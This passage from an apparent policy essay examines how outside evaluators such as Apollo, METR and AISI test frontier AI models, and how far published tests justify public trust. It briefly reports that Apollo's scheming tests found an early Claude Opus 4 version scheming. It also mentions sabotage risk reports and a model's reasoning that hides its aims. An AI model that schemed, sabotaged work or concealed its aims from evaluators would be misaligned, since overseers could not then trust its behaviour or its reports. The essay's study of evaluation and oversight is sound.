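The version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic released that May was later than the one Apollo had tested, so it is unfair to describe this as a company overruling its evaluator, as people sometimes do. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, and that changes to the training data in the following weeks had greatly reduced it. The training examples that staff had accidentally left out may have been part of the problem, since the early versions were too obedient to their instructions and Apollo's scheming tests generally give a model a goal to pursue.

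By Anthropic's account, Apollo mostly confirmed what the company already knew. Apollo also compared the model with other companies' models, which Anthropic was less able to do, and made a blunt recommendation that would have been awkward for Anthropic if it had wanted to use the early version. Nothing in the system card suggests that the recommendation delayed the launch or led to the changes in training.

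The outcome was good if Anthropic was right about the later versions, but the evidence for that came from Anthropic's own tests. Apollo's advice applied to a version that was never released, and readers of the system card had no equally prominent outside verdict on the released one. The natural way to check the fix would have been for Apollo to repeat its tests on the version Anthropic planned to release.

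Under a strict reading of the Belfer definition, this case would count as no response to Apollo, because Anthropic documented a specific mitigation but attributed it to work it was already doing. Yet Anthropic published the finding and says it largely fixed the problem. A company that already knew about a fault can't honestly credit the outsider with the fix. A fairer record would have a separate category for faults the company already knew about, with a date to support the claim.

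### Where companies have to answer

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Air accident investigation and drug regulation are useful models because they give outsiders very different powers.

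Air accident investigators publish safety recommendations addressed to whoever could prevent the next accident, such as an aircraft manufacturer, an airline or a regulator, but they generally can't enforce them. Under the European Union's Regulation 996/2010, the recipient has 90 days to reply with the action it has taken or is considering and the time it needs, or with its reasons for taking no action. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the recipient whether they consider the reply adequate, and must give reasons if they disagree with a decision to take no action.

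American law is narrower. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but the statute doesn't require airlines or manufacturers to do either. The board still asks them for replies and keeps a public record of whether each reply was acceptable.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can compel drug companies to act on outside safety findings. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect of a drug it sells must report it to the FDA within 15 days, even if the information came from a single doctor with no power over the company. If the FDA concludes that new safety information belongs on the drug's label, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed. The FDA can order the change if the explanation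 doesn't persuade it, and can fine a company that refuses.

AI companies could adopt the accident investigators' system almost immediately. It requires no licence or new regulator, and it lets a company reject a finding it considers wrong, which matters because competent teams in this field often disagree about what a test result means. A reply such as "we knew about this in March and fixed it in April" would also supply most of the information missing from the Belfer data. Ninety days would be too long, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June, so a company could reply on time about a model it had already replaced. Two or three weeks would be more reasonable, with less time for a fault that attackers could exploit immediately.

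A duty to reply is weakest when a company gives a poor reason for doing nothing and doesn't mind looking bad. Only a power like the FDA's would help then, but to use it fairly a regulator would need firmer measurements than AI evaluators can usually offer. Drug regulators also have an advantage because companies need their approval before selling a drug.

Neither system would work if the developer could suppress the finding. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a plan in response to evaluators' recommendations, and point out that readers need a detailed report to judge whether the plan is adequate. They also want a guarantee that developers cannot block publication of evaluators' findings. Air accident investigators publish their own reports, so a manufacturer can't suppress a recommendation by declining to approve it.

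OpenAI publicly answered the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, which is close to what the accident investigators' rule requires. But it did so voluntarily, and it had requested the reviewers' advice about its own experiment. An evaluator with a finding the company didn't ask for has no right to an answer.

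## Whether outside testing lends more credibility than it earns

When a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, people may trust the model more even if the test gave them no reason to. Legitimacy is public acceptance of a decision as properly made, whether or not the evidence supports it. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim. A launch announcement that names a respected evaluator but omits its findings may add legitimacy without adding assurance.

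*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more modest job auditors take on. The gap is an old problem in financial auditing, and it persisted even after the reforms that followed the Enron scandal. It is probably wider in AI, where evaluators are still working out what they can promise.

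### Would the public have learned of a bad result?

A fairly good way to tell whether outside testing has earned the credibility it lends is to ask whether the company would have made the same announcement whatever the testers found. If so, the announcement is no evidence about the model.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. An outside test finds the flaw 60% of the time if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. Let s be the chance that finding the flaw would have changed what the public was told. A reassuring announcement then appears for every sound model, and for a flawed one with probability 1 − 0.6s. For someone who reads the announcement, the chance that the model is flawed is

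0.2(1 − 0.6s) / [0.8 + 0.2(1 − 0.6s)].

| Chance that a bad finding would have changed the announcement (s) | Chance of a flaw after reading it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% |

Someone who assumes that any bad finding would have been made public lowers their estimate from 20% to 9%. If the chance of that, s, is really 50%, the test justifies only about half of the drop, and if s is zero, it justifies none of it.

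A developer's veto over an honest evaluator's report doesn't make s zero if people expect the report, because they would notice its absence. But the developer may not have told anyone that a test was under way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors usually work with the company and let it fix problems before they publish, which is one reason to expect published findings to look good. A company that has fixed a flaw is entitled to announce reassuring results, but readers can't tell it from a company that did nothing unless the report describes both the flaw and the repair.

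If Gemini had done badly in AVERI's secure-hardware test, the public would not have learned of it. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the model's performance, and no safety score was published. That is fine for a pilot meant to try out the hardware. But the fact that AVERI tested Gemini does not show that the model is safe, because the two organisations could have published the same technical paper after a terrible result.

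### The sceptical argument

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, thinks outside evaluation does more harm than good. ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on AI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Alfour says the group has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom support its campaign.

Early in 2026 he also argued against evaluations, saying that they matter only if they have legal consequences, that they move the burden of proof from companies to the public, and that evaluators depend on the companies they test. He concluded that evaluators' work helps the companies' reputations more than it helps safety. He has an interest in this conclusion, which he openly acknowledges, because he would like donors to fund campaigns such as ControlAI's instead.

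#### Tests without a law behind them

Alfour starts from Apollo Research's account of how its work is supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent outside audits and action when the results were worrying. Alfour answers that no such regulation existed.

He was too sweeping about audits. When he wrote, the EU's Code of Practice already called for its signatories to get independent outside evaluations, and Illinois has since passed its audit law. He was closer to the truth about action, since neither the Code nor the Illinois law lets an outside evaluator stop a release, and the American bills that would give a regulator that power have not passed.

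Alfour also wrote that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model. The American government has since restricted at least two. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners because the government asked it to, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that an export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market at the time.

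A government will now hold a model back, but these cases do little to support the defence of outside testing. OpenAI cites the government's request, not an outside evaluator's finding, as the reason for its limited launch. In Anthropic's case, the government used its export powers, which it would have had even if no evaluator existed.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar complaint in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*. She says people once hoped that test results would shock lawmakers into acting, but that the results have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand what is going on.

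Babcock's point extends to lawmakers. On 30 September, METR published written testimony to the US Senate by its president, Chris Painter, on the Hugging Face break-in and similar risks across the industry. METR staff had gone to OpenAI's offices to investigate the break-in, so the Senate had a source other than OpenAI. No law required that investigation, but it informed people who could pass such a law, which has some value even if they don't pass one.

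#### Who has to prove what

Experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else. Alfour thinks a company should therefore have to prove that its research won't kill everyone before continuing it. He accuses evaluators of assuming instead that a company may continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

Evaluators can't have shifted the legal burden onto the public, because it was already there. In most legal systems, a company may sell a new kind of product until lawmakers decide otherwise. American drug makers could once do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that approval before sale was required only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

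Alfour's point about what people come to regard as normal is stronger. A headline that testers "found no evidence" of some danger suggests that the company doesn't need to prove anything more. AISI refuses to call any system safe, but the headline can still mislead people who don't know that.

Anthropic's risk reports look like an answer to him, because in them the company has to argue that the risk is low and METR judges the argument. But METR (2026), which found the February report's argument inadequate, is dated May, three months after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale. METR accepted the report's conclusion on other evidence, so it had no reason to demand a withdrawal. Still, Anthropic bore the burden of proof only in that it had to make its argument first, since the arrangement didn't oblige it to do anything about the model when that argument failed.

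#### Can a dependent evaluator be candid?

Alfour says insiders have told him they can't criticise a company in public without risking their access to its models. He also lists the shared staff and friendships between evaluators and companies, which are real, and calls the evaluators the companies' subordinates.

Evaluators' dependence on AI companies is a reason to expect some leniency, but it doesn't show how much. Their published findings are better evidence. An evaluator that simply deferred to Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly that the company's argument was inadequate, or to advise it not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, as Apollo did. But the public can't tell from the published record whether companies blocked other criticisms.

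Alfour suggests that evaluators sometimes have reason to side with companies against regulation. METR's comment on the American government's AI Action Plan is a counterexample. METR recommended that the government prepare for and consider mandatory outside oversight of safety plans above some threshold of scale, along with mandatory reporting of large training runs. Asking the government to consider these measures is much weaker than calling for the ban Alfour wants, but an evaluator subordinate to the companies would not have volunteered the recommendation.

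He also complains that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, and that people take their silence as a sign that nothing is urgent. He searched their websites for the word "extinction" and got no results for AISI, one for Apollo and two for METR. This is weak evidence, since an organisation can write about "catastrophic risk" and mean much the same. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), a talk by METR's founder, explicitly presented evaluations as a way to reduce existential risk, but she gave it at an effective altruism conference, where the audience already took that risk seriously.

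#### Reputation or safety?

Alfour's conclusion is a comparison, so it needs evidence on both sides. On safety, outside testing has led to some real repairs. For example, CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. The Belfer Center reports that 86% of serious findings had no documented response, but this figure doesn't account for undocumented fixes.

Researchers could measure the effect on reputation by showing one group a launch announcement, showing another group the same announcement with a line about outside testing, and asking both how likely the model is to have a serious flaw. The difference between their answers is the credibility that the line lends. Comparing that difference with what the terms of the test justify would show how much of the credibility the test had earned. Without such figures, both Alfour's claim that outside testing lends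 more credibility than it earns and the opposite claim are guesses.

Even a true and well-supported finding can lend too much credibility. Suppose an evaluator tells a minister that today's models can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. The minister may forget the "yet", stop worrying, and regret the conversation two years later. Better access and contracts wouldn't prevent this misunderstanding.

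### The case for practising now

The strongest defence of voluntary testing is that it prepares the way for compulsory testing, even if most of what Alfour says about its present terms is right. Lawmakers can't sensibly require a test before anyone knows how to do it and there are auditors to carry it out. So somebody has to develop the methods, train the staff and write the first contracts before there is a law, and the companies will allow this only on terms they find acceptable. When a law comes, it will only have to make an existing practice compulsory. Illinois will need people who can audit a frontier developer in 2028, and two of the bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations.

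This is a good argument, and recent experience supports it. METR's access and its freedom to publish about Anthropic are much greater than they were in 2023. But the argument holds only if the practice leads to better terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes early norms as a kind of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later demand, and bad norms can become entrenched just as easily as good ones. A company could tell a legislator that its lawyers have always approved evaluators' reports and that nobody objected. Evaluators who accept weak terms as an experiment would have a stronger defence if they announced when the experiment ends and which terms they won't accept again.

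Defenders can also argue that even a limited check makes lying riskier. If no outsider has seen a company's evidence, only an employee can contradict what the company says about it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could have spotted a public version that misrepresented the private one. Anthropic knew this when it wrote the public version. A company that expects a review may also strengthen its safeguards earlier. A count of responses to findings would miss that benefit, because the company fixes the fault before the outsider can find it.

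But an evaluator deters false claims only if it can speak up about them, and METR could not in its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that all of this work was under a non-disclosure agreement, and that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to affect release decisions. The pilots may have taught METR a great deal, but they were worth almost nothing as a check on the companies' public statements, and METR has never claimed otherwise.

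### Disclaimers that few people read

METR (2026) attached a similar disclaimer to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that the redactions in another report on an OpenAI model were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the report as formal oversight.

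Few evaluators in any industry are this frank. But the company has no reason to repeat the disclaimer in its launch announcement, where most people will hear about the test.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels every model evaluation it lists "Partnership" or "No company involvement", but "Partnership" covers both the GPT-4 pilot, when METR had no right to disclose its findings, and the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Readers would learn much more from a column stating who could block or change each report.

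### Three announcements

The following announcements are invented, but companies publish things quite like them.

The statement "Outside experts tested the model before release" would be true even if every expert had urged the company not to release it. It doesn't name the experts, so a journalist can't ask them. It should not change how worried a reader is. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that real system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, or don't name the evaluators used.

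Suppose a company announces that X reviewed its model, and attaches a summary saying X found no sign that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Readers now have a result and can ask X about it. But if the company wrote the summary, it may have left out that X had three days, or that X found something alarming about biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting companies publish summaries if the auditor attests that they are fair. The announcement deserves some weight if it comes with that attestation; otherwise, readers are mostly trusting the company. They are also relying on X to respond if the company misrepresents it, which X's contract may not allow.

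"X had the final model, its raw chain of thought and our internal test reports for four weeks. It chose its own tests and could publish without our approval. We did not show it our security records. X agrees that the risk is low, but thinks our tests for deception are too weak to support what we say about deception." This is the least flattering of the three statements but the most useful, because the reader learns what X could have found and that at least one unwelcome opinion reached the public. The reader also knows not to draw any conclusion about security.

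METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. In its review of the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment tests and recommended closer study of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides a model's aims. For the report on automated research, METR published its original and updated reviews, and explained in an appendix how it worked and which non-public material it used.

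A company could exploit this format by allowing one or two minor objections to look open. Disagreement is better evidence of openness when it concerns a claim that the release depended on. An evaluator that agrees with everything may still have judged independently, as long as it was free to disagree.

### What to find out before trusting a test

In the calculation above, an announcement justifies confidence only to the extent that the test could have found a flaw and that finding one would have changed what the public heard. If either chance is zero, the announcement should not change a reader's estimate. If an evaluator can publish anything but has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the announcement lowers the 20% estimate only to 18%. Readers therefore need facts about both chances.

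These help in judging whether the test would have found a flaw:

- which version the evaluator tested, and whether customers get the same one
- what access it had, and for how long
- who chose the questions, and what the company refused to show
- what result would have counted as bad, preferably written down before the test began.

And these help in judging whether anyone would have heard about it:

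- who the evaluator is, who pays it, and who can end the work
- who wrote the published text, who could change or block it, and whether anything important is missing
- where the evaluator disagrees with the company, and what the company did about it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit reports contain much of this, including any exclusions and the reasons for them. It also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

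Readers can treat missing facts in much the same way. A company whose evaluator was free to publish a bad result has good reason to say so, because that freedom makes a good result more convincing. If an announcement omits the evaluator's rights, the most likely explanation is that they were weak. Sometimes the omission will just be careless, and an email to the evaluator may settle it. The right to publish is also the easiest item on the list to check, since understanding the answer takes no technical knowledge.
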